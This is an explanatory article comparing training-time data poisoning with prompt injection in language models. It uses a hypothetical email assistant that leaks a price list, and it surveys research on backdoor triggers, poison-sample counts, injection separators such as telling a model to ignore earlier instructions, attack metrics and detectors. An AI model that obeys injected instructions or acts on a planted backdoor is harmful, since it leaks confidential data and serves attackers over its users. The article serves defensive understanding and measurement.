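# Training-Data Poisoning and Prompt Injection: One Threat or Two?

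## The two routes of attack: what a model learns and what it reads

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training, and on the context, which is all the text the model has in front of it. An outsider can tamper with either. In training-time poisoning, the attacker adds or alters training data so that the finished model behaves as the attacker wants. In prompt injection, the attacker places an instruction in the context so that the model follows it instead of the user, usually by hiding it in a web page, document or email that the model will later read.

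Both routes can cause the same damage. An imaginary assistant in a manufacturer's purchasing department summarizes the emails that suppliers sent overnight. It can open files on the department's shared drive and send mail. One morning it forwards a confidential price list to an address outside the company. This could happen because someone poisoned the data used to tune the model, so that a harmless-looking reference code in a supplier's email set off the forwarding. It could also happen with clean weights, if the email contained an instruction to forward the file.

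### Training, and whose data goes into it

Training starts from random weights and proceeds in stages, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, set out. The first and longest stage is pretraining. The developer runs the model over an enormous body of text, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. In symbols, it maximizes

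L(U) = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

where the u's are the tokens of the text, k is how many earlier tokens the model can use, and Θ stands for the weights. The formula has no term for who wrote the text or why. If a page planted by an attacker gets through the developer's filters, it pulls on the weights in the same way as a page from an encyclopedia.

A pretrained model continues text and is not yet very useful as an assistant. Instruction tuning, a form of fine-tuning, trains it further on a smaller set of requests paired with good answers. Models also learn to use tools at this stage, from examples in which the right answer is a correctly formed command. Preference tuning comes next. In the common version, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which one they would prefer, and the developer adjusts the first model to produce answers that the second scores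 highly. After that, the weights normally stay fixed. A model in use can pick up a pattern from examples in its context, but this doesn't change the weights and lasts only as long as the examples stay there.

Outsiders' data can enter at each of these stages. Two disclosures from 2026 indicate how much, and both follow the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model learned from more than 10 trillion tokens of text. The sources include Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), pages collected by OpenAI's own crawler, private datasets from third parties, examples written by vendors and hired professionals, and conversations from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, unless users opted out. Some of the data dates from August 2026, less than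 a month before release. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, has a similar list. It adds preference data used in reinforcement learning, and chats that users sent in through feedback buttons or otherwise allowed the company to use. Both companies describe filtering the material, and neither document reports an attack.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model means an impractical amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption by pretraining 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They planted documents that taught a model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase and to behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 planted documents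 but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

It is unknown whether the number stays near 250 for today's largest models. GPT-6 Astra's training text is at least 38 times the size of the largest set in the experiment, and producing gibberish is a much simpler behavior to plant than forwarding the right file to the right address. In a separate test, further pretraining on clean text also slowly weakened the planted behavior.

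Version A enters at the tuning stage, where the datasets are far smaller. Suppose the firm that built the assistant bought several thousand emails paired with example answers from a contractor. Nearly all of them teach the assistant to summarize clearly. In a few, the email contains a particular reference code and the answer includes a command to forward a file. Tuning makes that command more probable after that code, by the same process that makes a good summary more probable after an ordinary email. The result is a backdoor, a behavior stored in the weights that appears only when a trigger (here, the code) is present.

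No experiment described here planted exactly this backdoor in an email assistant. The closest is another test by Souly and colleagues, who fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the dataset. The researchers note that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate. They add that how practical this would be is less well studied than tampering with the public web.

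### What a model reads while it works

A model with fixed weights retains nothing between calls. Any information it needs about today's emails has to be in the context, which has a maximum length called the context window. Ordinary software around the model selects what goes into the context. Van Duijn and colleagues call this software the harness, and define an agentic language model as the model plus its harness.

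The harness can fill the context in several ways. For retrieval, it splits documents into short passages, indexes them by their words and meaning, finds those closest to the question and pastes in the best few. For tool use, the model writes a structured request such as "open this file", and the harness carries it out and adds the result to the context as text. An agent repeats this cycle, using each result to choose the next step, until the task is done. For long-term memory, the harness saves notes or summaries and pastes them into later sessions. A sentence from a supplier's email on Monday can therefore reappear in the context on Friday, when people may have forgotten where it came from.

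When the purchasing assistant starts its summary, its context holds the builder's standing instructions, the user's request, the night's emails, and perhaps a passage from a supplier contract and some notes from last week, all in one sequence of tokens. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) represents the operation in its simplest form as F(p‖d), where F is the model, p is the developer's prompt, d is the outside data, and ‖ means joining one string to the end of another.

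Developers do mark the boundaries between parts of a prompt. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025) describes a typical layout, with one delimiter before the trusted instruction, another before the untrusted data and a third where the answer should begin. Chat models use similar tags for the system, user, assistant and tool roles. The tags are also supposed to indicate how much authority each part has. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell write in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) that "tool outputs should inform but not command". But a tag is only more tokens, and its authority depends on what the model learned to do with it. Ye and colleagues argue that models often go by a passage's style, so they treat text that sounds like a user's request as one, whatever its tag. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026)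 likewise describes delimiters and role labels as useful but not a hard security boundary.

Prompt injection looks similar to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. The fix was to send the command and the user's input separately, so that the database engine can never interpret the input as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models will ever have an equivalent fix. He reasons that a database engine handles commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. In one of his examples, a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the screening software to approve it.

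Version B uses the same trick in an email. Below the delivery dates, the supplier's message contains an instruction to send the current price list to a certain address before writing the summary. The attacker hasn't changed the model's weights. The model follows the instruction because its developers tuned it to follow instructions in its context.

The two versions overlap, since the reference code in version A also arrives by email, and some attacks need both poisoned data and injected text. But a person reading the email in version B could recognize its request as suspicious, while the code in version A is a string of letters and digits like those on any invoice.

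### Who could notice

Three parties might catch the forwarding: the user in the purchasing department, the operator who runs the assistant (here the manufacturer's IT department), and the developer who tuned the model.

| | Version A: poisoned tuning data | Version B: instruction in the email |
|---|---|---|
| User | A normal summary and a normal-looking email; perhaps an odd item in the sent folder | The same, plus the instruction itself if the user opens the email and the attacker left the text visible |
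| Operator | A log in which an ordinary email comes just before an unexplained forwarding | A log with the instruction in it word for word, then the forwarding |
| Developer | Good test results; a few strange examples in the tuning data, for someone who knows to look | Good test results and clean tuning data; no sign of the attack unless the operator reports it |

The operator's row depends on keeping good logs. David C suggests recording enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output and its use of tools. Such a log largely reveals the cause in version B, but in version A it shows only what happened. The operator could then rerun the email with one piece removed at a time until the forwarding stopped, which would identify the reference code as the trigger. Giving the same email to an unrelated model would also help, because the forwarding should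 disappear in A, while in B the second model may well obey the instruction too.

In A, the developer's tests look fine because ordinary tests do not contain the code and so never trigger the backdoor. Souly and colleagues warn that typical evaluations can miss backdoors for this reason. The developer may also be several companies, one that pretrained the model, another that tuned it and a third that sold the examples, and perhaps only the last two have the poisoned examples. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) separates data poisoning, where the victim trains on bad data, from model poisoning, where the attacker controls the training and hands over a finished model. Someone who downloads a model of the second kind may have no training data to inspect.

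### Measuring attacks and detectors

Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. If the IT department sends the version A assistant 50 test emails containing the code and it forwards the file 45 times, the rate is 90%. An attacker who plants a backdoor also wants the model to behave normally the rest of the time, because an assistant that forwarded files after every tenth ordinary email would soon be taken out of service. Fendley and colleagues call the measure of this normal behavior clean performance.

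An attack with a low success rate can still be dangerous if the attacker can repeat it. If the instruction in version B works 2% of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 50 such emails has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

A typical detector gives each email a suspicion score, and the system blocks the email or raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold the operator picks. One measure of a detector is its false-positive rate, the share of clean emails that score above the threshold. If the detector flags 10 of 1,000 clean emails, the rate is 1%. At that rate, a company that receives 5,000 clean emails a day gets 50 false alarms daily, perhaps for months without a real attack.

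Moving the threshold trades missed attacks against false alarms, so researchers often report a figure that does not depend on it. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen attacked input above a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three attacked emails score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four clean ones score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The attacked email scores higher in all but one of the twelve possible pairs (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.0.

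At a threshold of 0.65, this detector catches two of the three attacks and flags no clean emails. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches the third attack but also flags one clean email in four. A detector can have a high AUROC and still force this kind of trade-off. For example, a detector that scores 98% of clean emails below every attack and the other 2% above every attack has an AUROC of 0.98, but any threshold that catches an attack also flags at least 2% of the clean emails, which is 100 a day for the same company.

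A researcher could report an attack success rate and an AUROC for both versions of the purchasing assistant, but the manufacturer could not tell from these measures which protection to buy. It could pay for a filter on incoming email, an audit of the tuning data, a monitor on the assistant's actions, or a rule that the assistant may never send files outside the company. It also cannot know which version it will face until something goes wrong, so it needs to work out whether A and B call for the same protection.

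## How each literature defines the attacker, the trigger and success

The manufacturer could look for advice in research on poisoning and backdoors and in research on prompt injection. Researchers in both fields use "trigger" and "attack success rate", but often for different things. Test results for a defense apply only to the kind of attack the researchers had in mind, so the manufacturer first needs to know how each field defines that attack.

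### Two formulas

A backdoored model has two modes of behavior, so its definition has two lines:

M(x) = the attacker's response, if x ∈ Xₜ

M(x) = the normal response, otherwise

Here M is the model, x is an input (everything in the context), and Xₜ is the trigger set, which contains every input with the trigger in it. The symbol ∈ means "belongs to". *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula of this form. Its attack combines poisoning with prompt injection, so the attacker's response is the model's answer to an instruction hidden in the same input. In a plain backdoor like version A, nothing in the input describes the response. Xₜ is every batch of emails containing the reference code, and the model forwards the price list because its weights link the code to that action.

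For prompt injection, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment*, write:

f(sₜ ⊕ xₜ ⊕ z ⊕ sₑ ⊕ xₑ) ≈ f(sₑ ⊕ xₑ)

Here f is the model and ⊕ joins strings. The subscript t now stands for "target", which in this literature means the user's own task. So sₜ is the target instruction ("summarize these emails") and xₜ is the target data (the emails). The separator z is text meant to make the model abandon that task. The injected instruction is sₑ ("send a file"), and xₑ is the data it needs, such as an address. The sign ≈ means that the two responses have the same meaning.

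The right-hand side is what the model would do if it received only the attacker's prompt, so the formula describes an attacker who has taken the user's place. It has no line for normal behavior and doesn't need one, because the weights are unchanged and the model handles an email without the injected text as it did before. Training on poisoned examples, however, could change how the model handles any email, so the attacker has to keep its behavior mostly the same.

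### What the attacker can touch, and when

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes attackers by their capabilities. An attacker with training data control can insert or modify training samples. One with resource control can modify documents or web pages that the model will read while in use. The same act may involve either capability. For example, editing a supplier's public web page is resource control when an assistant retrieves the page, and training data control when a crawler collects it to train a later model.

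Other ways into the training data have no such double use. An attacker can publish a poisoned dataset on a sharing site such as Hugging Face, or take a job labeling data, as Chen and colleagues suggest. Some dataset publishers distribute a list of web addresses instead of the text, and Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to buy some of those domains and replace their content. Shao and colleagues add user feedback as a route. The attacker sends a chatbot a prompt with an injected instruction, then rates the answer "good" if the model followed the instruction. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that each stage of the tuning after pretraining draws on different and potentially untrusted sources, so attackers may have several ways in there too.

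The order in which the two sides act favors the defender in poisoning and the attacker in prompt injection. Souly and colleagues defend publishing their results on the grounds that a poisoning attacker must choose the poisoned samples before the model is trained, and the defender can then inspect both the dataset and the trained model. In prompt injection, the defender usually acts first. The assistant is already running when the attacker writes the email, and if the first attempt fails, the attacker can reword it and try again.

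Assumptions about what the attacker knows vary more within each literature than between the two. Fendley and colleagues observe that many data-poisoning researchers assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure and can therefore test the attack in advance. Chen and colleagues give their attacker no control over training or over how the model runs afterwards. *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a test suite for attacks on agents and defenses against them, assumes an attacker who knows nothing about the model's architecture, training data or weights but can add malicious tools to the agent's toolkit. Someone whose only access is a supplier's mailbox probably couldn't add those tools.

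A poisoning attacker sometimes has to act again once the model is in use. In version A, someone has to send an email with the reference code. But Fendley and colleagues also describe backdoors with an "identity trigger", where the attacker leaves the input alone and the behavior appears on inputs that already have some property, such as a political topic. A model with such a backdoor could forward files whenever any supplier mentioned a certain metal, without further action by the attacker. In prompt injection, the attacker must always get text into the context, although they can place it in a page or a stored note long before the model reads it.

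### Codes and readable instructions

Fendley and colleagues divide triggers into concrete triggers and meta-triggers. Concrete triggers are fixed edits to the text, such as adding the meaningless string "cf" to the end of a sentence. Meta-triggers are properties that no single string captures, such as an unusual sentence structure. Chen and colleagues cite work that used future events as the trigger. The definition of a backdoor allows all of these, because Xₜ can be any set of inputs the model can tell apart from others. A date or a user's location could also be a trigger if the harness puts it in the context.

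In prompt injection, the nearest thing to a trigger is the separator. Shao and colleagues test five:

- nothing at all
- a line break
- a sentence telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions
- a false statement that the task is complete
- the "Combined Attack", which strings the last three together

Since the first of these is empty, the separator is optional. The injected instruction is the essential part, and unlike the reference code in version A, any model or person can read it. The instruction and the code are both input that triggers the behavior the attacker wants, which is why some researchers call both prompt trigger attacks.

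A backdoor can require a near-exact match to its trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this with near-trigger accuracy, the share of cases in which the model behaves normally when it sees a string that resembles the trigger but isn't it. The share stayed high in their tuning experiments. Injected instructions can still work after larger changes to the text. When Zhang and colleagues reworded prompts that contained direct injections, which are placed in the user's own prompt, the average success rate across 13 models fell from 78% to 57%. The comparison is loose, since the experiments used different models and different changes to the text, but it fits the definitions, because a paraphrase can easily destroy a code but leave an instruction's meaning intact.

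### What counts as success

Poisoning researchers usually report clean performance alongside the attack success rate. In one of Souly and colleagues' experiments, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and clean accuracy was the share of trigger-free texts that the model continued in English.

Prompt injection researchers mostly ask whether the model completed the injected task, but they disagree about what else it may do. Shao and colleagues compare two versions of a measure they call attack success value, or ASV. They take the soft version from an earlier benchmark by Liu and colleagues and add a stricter one of their own:

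ASV-soft = average of C

ASV-hard = average of C × G

For each test, C is 1 if the response gives the correct answer to the injected task and 0 if it doesn't. G is 0 if the response also contains an answer to the user's task, even a wrong one, and 1 if it contains none. (This is the version for tasks with fixed answers. For summarizing and correcting grammar, both quantities can take values in between.)

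Suppose the user asks whether a post is hateful, and the post contains a hidden instruction to decide whether two other sentences mean the same thing. In four of ten tests, the model correctly answers only the hidden question. In two, it correctly answers the hidden question and also judges the post. In the other four, it only judges the post. The soft value is 6/10 because it counts every correct answer to the hidden question. The hard value is 4/10 because it excludes the two responses that also judged the post.

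The difference can be this large in practice. Shao and colleagues tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on clean data and attacked it with the Combined Attack on 49 pairs of tasks. The average soft value was 0.56 and the average hard value was 0.37. After tuning on data that included poisoned examples, which rewarded the model for answering only the injected prompt, the values were 0.71 and 0.70. Poisoning raised the attack's success by 0.15 on the soft measure and 0.33 on the hard measure. Shao and colleagues give the larger figure in their introduction.

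For the purchasing assistant, ASV-hard gives the wrong result. In version B, the assistant forwards the price list and then writes a good summary. That is the best outcome for an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed, but ASV-hard would score it as a failure because the assistant also did what the user asked. ASV-hard suits the narrower question of whether the injection pulled the model away from its original task.

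Both values also depend on how good the model is at the injected task, since C compares its response with the correct answer. A model that follows every injection but gets a quarter of the answers wrong can't score above 0.75, even though it satisfies the formula with the ≈ sign every time. Chen and colleagues instead record a success if the answer to the injected instruction appears anywhere in the response, which is close to the soft value. Zhang and colleagues record one when an agent uses all the tools the attacker wanted it to use. Success rates measured under these different rules can't be compared directly.

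### Counting poisoned documents

Poisoning researchers also ask how much bad data an attack needs, a question that hardly arises for prompt injection. They have often answered with a percentage. Souly and colleagues cite earlier pretraining work that assumed an attacker with 0.1% of the data, and Vassilev and colleagues, writing in March 2025, still speak of "a relatively small portion of the total dataset". In October 2025, Souly and colleagues reported that 250 documents were enough at every model size they tested, which is a strong reason to count documents instead.

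The researchers trained each model on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, and inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary writing, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. To test whether the amount of clean data mattered by itself, they also trained the two smallest of the four model sizes (600 million and 2 billion weights) on half and on double the usual amount of text. They ran every combination three times.

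To test a model, the researchers had it continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. A value of 50 is roughly what one would get if every token were picked at random from 50 equally likely options. The researchers judged that a rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant visibly broken text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was over 200 at the end of training for all four model sizes.

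Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text. That share was more than twenty times as large as for the largest model. The percentages alone suggest attacks of very different strength, although the number of documents was the same. The old assumption of 0.1% distorts the comparison further, because it amounts to about 155,000 documents of this length for the 13-billion-weight model and some 7,000 for the smallest. If the requirement stays near 250, a growing dataset makes the attack easier, since there are more places to hide them.

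The pattern held for other behaviors. For the switch to German, the team resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%. Whatever the share, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on so far. In fine-tuning, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference, and the same was true for GPT-3.5 Turbo when the researchers tuned it through OpenAI's public service. They suggest that larger models may learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution. Clean text also almost never contains the trigger, so training on it probably does little directly to change how a model responds to the trigger.

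Percentages can even reverse a comparison between papers. Chen and colleagues poisoned 2,000 of their 100,000 tuning examples, twenty times as many as Shao and colleagues, who added 100 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones. Yet the reported poisoning rate was 2% for Chen and colleagues and 10% for Shao and colleagues. The two attacks had different aims, so neither the count nor the percentage shows which is more efficient, but only the count indicates how much work the attacker would have to do.

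For a developer, this means that adding clean data is a poor defense and that filtering is worth measuring precisely. If a filter catches 99% of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through would have to plant about 25,000. The figure of 250 is less certain than the pattern. Souly and colleagues found that the German attack needed more examples when many of them fell into the same training step. They also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the tuning that turns a model into an assistant, and they call earlier findings on this inconclusive.

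Prompt injection has no comparable quantity. One email can be enough, and the attacker's costs lie in the number of attempts.

### A "backdoor" that leaves the weights alone

Researchers use these terms inconsistently, which makes the definitions so far harder to apply. For example, Zhang and colleagues' Agent Security Bench includes an attack they call a Plan-of-Thought backdoor. The attacker poses as a prompt-writing expert and supplies the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that its builder gives it. The prompt contains worked examples of tasks with step-by-step plans. In some examples, the task includes a trigger, such as a short string of symbols, and the plan has an extra step that uses the attacker's tool. When the trigger appears in a real request, the agent imitates those examples. Without the trigger, it is supposed to work normally.

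The attacker in this scenario can't change the model's weights, and Zhang and colleagues call the attack "training-free". It succeeded in every test on GPT-4o and in 96% of tests on GPT-4o mini, but in under 5% on Mixtral 8x7B. The average success rate over the 13 models was 42%.

The attack is called a backdoor because it fits the first formula. If M stands for the whole agent, including its system prompt, then M gives the attacker's response to inputs with the trigger and the normal response to the rest. The formula doesn't specify where the rule is stored, but the remedy depends on it. The builder can remove this backdoor by deleting the examples from the prompt, whereas an audit of the training data or a scan of the weights would not find it. One defense that Zhang and colleagues present with the attack shuffles the steps within the examples, which could not repair a poisoned model. This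 attack belongs with those that work through the context, since a backdoor is usually defined as a behavior stored in the weights.

The word "poisoning" has spread in the same way. In *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026) assume an adversary who cannot modify the model's weights, yet two of the four attacks they study are called memory poisoning and skill poisoning. In both, the attacker tampers with something the agent will read or use later, and the planted text may stay inactive until a trigger appears. Ruan and colleagues prefer "memory contamination" for the first, but keep the older label when they report benchmark results. A manufacturer that buys a product tested against "memory poisoning" would therefore have no evidence about version A.

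### How NIST and OWASP sort the two threats

One major division in the NIST taxonomy is between attacks on training and attacks on a model in use. Its chapter on generative AI covers data poisoning and model poisoning under supply chain attacks, and has a separate section on indirect prompt injection.

But the taxonomy also indexes attacks by the attacker's goal. Backdoor poisoning and indirect prompt injection both appear under integrity violations, in which the attacker makes the system serve the attacker's aims, and under privacy compromises. Versions A and B would both be privacy compromises, since each leaks a confidential price list. A company that organizes its defenses by the damage it fears will group the two threats together, while one that organizes them by point of entry will assign them to different teams.

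The other widely used lists come from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. OWASP (2026) released the current edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications in August. Prompt injection ranks first and data and model poisoning fifth, after supply chain risks, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Weaknesses in the indexes that retrieval systems search have a separate entry. The ranking does not reliably show how often each attack happens. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that practitioners put prompt injection first for the third year in a row even though recorded incidents are relatively few.

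OWASP's definitions are broader than the researchers' formulas. *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, from the previous edition, covers tampering with "pre-training, fine-tuning, or embedding data". Embeddings are the numerical representations that retrieval systems use to search text, so poisoning them can leave the language model's own weights unchanged. The same edition defines prompt injection as user prompts altering a model's behavior or output in unintended ways. Read literally, that includes a prompt containing a backdoor trigger. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a summary by the security vendor Invicti, says that the new edition extends the prompt injection entry to attacks that persist in an agent's memory and the poisoning entry to the subversion of fine-tuning.

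OWASP's second guide, the AI Exchange, has a simpler scheme. Its *Input threats* places prompt injection among attacks on a deployed system, and its *Development-time threats* treats data poisoning as a danger to the environment where developers prepare data and train models. Under this division, the developer is in a position to act against poisoning, and usually the operator is in a position to act against prompt injection. The division does not settle whether a single defense could stop both attacks, because forwarded files, for example, would look the same to a monitor on outgoing files whichever attack was used.

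| | Backdoor from training-time poisoning | Indirect prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Formal condition | Attacker's response if the input is in the trigger set, normal response otherwise | Response to the whole context ≈ response to the injected prompt alone |
| What the attacker changes | Training data and, through it, the weights | Text the model reads; the weights stay the same |
| When | Before training ends | While the system is in use |
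| Attacker's knowledge | Often includes the training procedure; the finished model does not exist yet | Often little about the model, but the attacker may be able to try again |
| Action needed at deployment | Someone must supply the trigger, unless it occurs naturally | The attacker must get text into the context |
| Trigger | Rare string, topic, sentence structure, date or location | Readable instruction, often after a separator |
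| Where the payload is | In the weights | In the context |
| Success | Attacker's behavior with the trigger and normal behavior without it | Injected task completed; under the hard value, the user's task must also go unanswered |
| Amount of effort | Number of poisoned documents | Number of attempts |
| NIST (2025) | Training-time attack, under supply chain | Attack on a deployed model, in its own section |
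| OWASP Top 10 (2026) | Fifth, data and model poisoning | First, prompt injection |

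## The case for one threat: every attack is a trigger in the input

Some researchers treat backdoors and prompt injections as two forms of the same attack. They note that in both version A and version B, the assistant forwards the price list only because someone added text to an email. To them, whether that text is a reference code or an instruction is only a detail of how the attacker prepared it.

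### One definition, one objective

Lin, Lao and colleagues (2025), in *UniGuardian*, put this into a formal definition. They use the term prompt trigger attacks for prompt injections, triggered backdoors and adversarial inputs, which are small edits that cause a model to make a mistake. (In one of their examples, adding "#Disappointed" to a favorable film review changed a model's verdict to negative.) The attacker adds a trigger t to a prompt x:

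xᵗ = x ⊕ t

The attack works if the response f(xᵗ, θ) serves the attacker's aim, where θ stands for the model's weights. The definition also says what should happen when someone masks words, which means replacing them with a blank token. If S is a set of words that the attack needs and the user's task does not, masking S should bring back roughly the normal response:

f(xᵗ ⊖ S, θ) ≈ f(x, θ)

In version A, S is the reference code, and in version B it is the instruction, or perhaps just its verb and the address. Lin and colleagues state that masking part of a trigger does not always deactivate it. For example, if an email contained two codes and either one worked, masking one would leave the other active.

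They then write down what the attacker is trying to achieve:

θ*, t* = arg min over θ and t of Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ ⊕ t, θ), yᵗ)

Here yᵗ is the output the attacker wants, and the loss L is small when the model gives that output a high probability. The sum runs over many prompts xᵢ because the trigger should work in any email. "Arg min" means the weights and trigger that make the sum as small as possible.

The attacks differ in what the attacker can adjust. In prompt injection, θ is fixed and the attacker searches only for a t that works. A backdoor attacker changes θ as well, through the poisoned data, and has a second goal, which is to keep the normal answers yᵢ to clean prompts:

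Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ, θ), yᵢ) + λ Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ ⊕ t, θ), yᵗ)

λ sets how much the attack counts relative to normal behavior. An attacker who can change θ can use almost anything as the trigger t, even a meaningless string like "cf", because training teaches the model to respond to it. If the attacker can't change θ, t has to be something the model already responds to, and a plain instruction is the obvious choice.

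Lin and colleagues used "cf" as the trigger for both kinds of attack. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model on poisoned data so that it refused to answer whenever "cf" appeared. In another, they did not change the weights but put a rule in the prompt telling the model to refuse if the question contained "cf".

### An instruction stored by training

An older experiment compares the two routes directly. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, trained a model to behave as if a hidden instruction had been added to certain requests. They call that instruction the virtual prompt, p, and define the attack like this:

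M(x) = response to x ⊕ p, if x ∈ Xₜ

M(x) = response to x, otherwise

This definition has the same two lines as the definition of a backdoor, but the first line describes a prompt injection. The trigger set Xₜ contains every request on some topic, such as Joe Biden. If a user asks for an analysis of Biden's health care plan, the attacker wants the model to answer as if the user had also asked it to be negative about him.

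To make the poisoned data, the researchers had ChatGPT write requests about the topic. They added the virtual prompt to each request and gave the result to a stronger "teacher" model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Then they deleted the virtual prompt and paired the original request with the teacher's slanted answer. They put 520 of these pairs into the 52,000 examples used to tune Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, so that 1% of the data was poisoned. Because the pairs didn't include the virtual prompt, the model had to infer it from the answers.

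For comparison, they wrote the instruction openly into the prompts of a clean Alpaca and the teacher. The table gives the percentage of responses that had the negative tone or the extra line of code the attacker wanted.

| Attacker's aim | Clean Alpaca, no instruction | Clean Alpaca, instruction in prompt | Poisoned Alpaca, no instruction | Teacher, instruction in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative about Joe Biden | 0.0 | 11.0 | 44.5 | 44.0 |
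| Negative about OpenAI | 6.0 | 21.0 | 72.0 | 76.5 |
| Negative about abortion | 10.0 | 25.5 | 32.0 | 34.0 |
| Extra line in Python code | 0.0 | 6.1 | 39.6 | 95.7 |

On all three topics, the poisoned model did what the attacker wanted more often than the clean model did when instructed to, and nearly as often as the teacher. Alpaca was not very good at following an instruction to be subtly negative, but the poisoned data contained 520 examples of a better model following it, so Alpaca didn't have to interpret the instruction itself. It learned something closer to the teacher's performance than to the wording of the instruction. Its answers about Biden also lost about as much quality as the teacher's. GPT-4's ratings fell by 2.0 points out of 10 for the poisoned model and 2.1 for the teacher, while ratings on general requests barely changed.

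Two controls support this reading. Adding the same Biden requests with the teacher's normal answers left the negative share at 0.5%, so extra exposure to the topic was not the cause. Applying the virtual prompt to random requests instead of ones about Biden produced a negative share of only 10.5%. Just 52 examples were enough to produce a negative share of about 40%.

The code attack worked less well. Yan and colleagues suggest the extra line was harder to learn because it was unrelated to the task and could appear anywhere in the program. So, at least with a few hundred examples, training can teach a model some instructions much more reliably than others.

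The main result supporting the one-threat view is that an instruction can move from the prompt into the weights and still work. Developers do this deliberately in context distillation, where they train a model to behave as though a certain prompt were always present. Yan and colleagues also describe a benign use of their method, in which the virtual prompt is an instruction to reason step by step and the trigger is any reasoning task.

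The experiment compared a bare request in the prompt with hundreds of worked examples in the training data, and the model given the request was weak even for 2023. The result therefore doesn't show that instructions generally work better in the weights than in the prompt. A closer comparison would put worked examples in the prompt too, or use a model that can follow the request.

### A backdoor written into the context

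In *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024) attacked models that classified texts after reading a few labeled examples in the prompt. In one task, the examples were film reviews marked positive or negative, and the researchers added the sentence "I watched this 3D movie" to some of the negative ones. The labels were all correct, so checking them would have revealed no error. The models still picked up the association and tended to call any review with that sentence negative.

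Across three datasets, the attack succeeded about 95% of the time on the OPT family of models, with little loss of accuracy on clean texts. The success rate on film reviews stayed above 90% with more than four poisoned examples. But the rate could depend heavily on the sentence's position. On one 6.7-billion-parameter model, it was 99.8% with the sentence at the end of each text, 36% at the beginning and 20% at random positions.

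The Plan-of-Thought attack on agents, described earlier, has the same structure. In both attacks, the attacker controls the worked examples in the prompt, but the sender of a supplier's email normally has no control over them.

Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, built the same backdoor with a prompt and with fine-tuning. In their scenario, which resembles that of the purchasing assistant, a company downloads a model to draft replies to customer support tickets. The attacker later sends in a ticket written in a particular style, such as that of the Bible, and the model adds the attacker's link to its reply. The rule that connects the style to the link is either in a hidden system prompt, with six worked examples, or in weights that the attacker fine-tuned.

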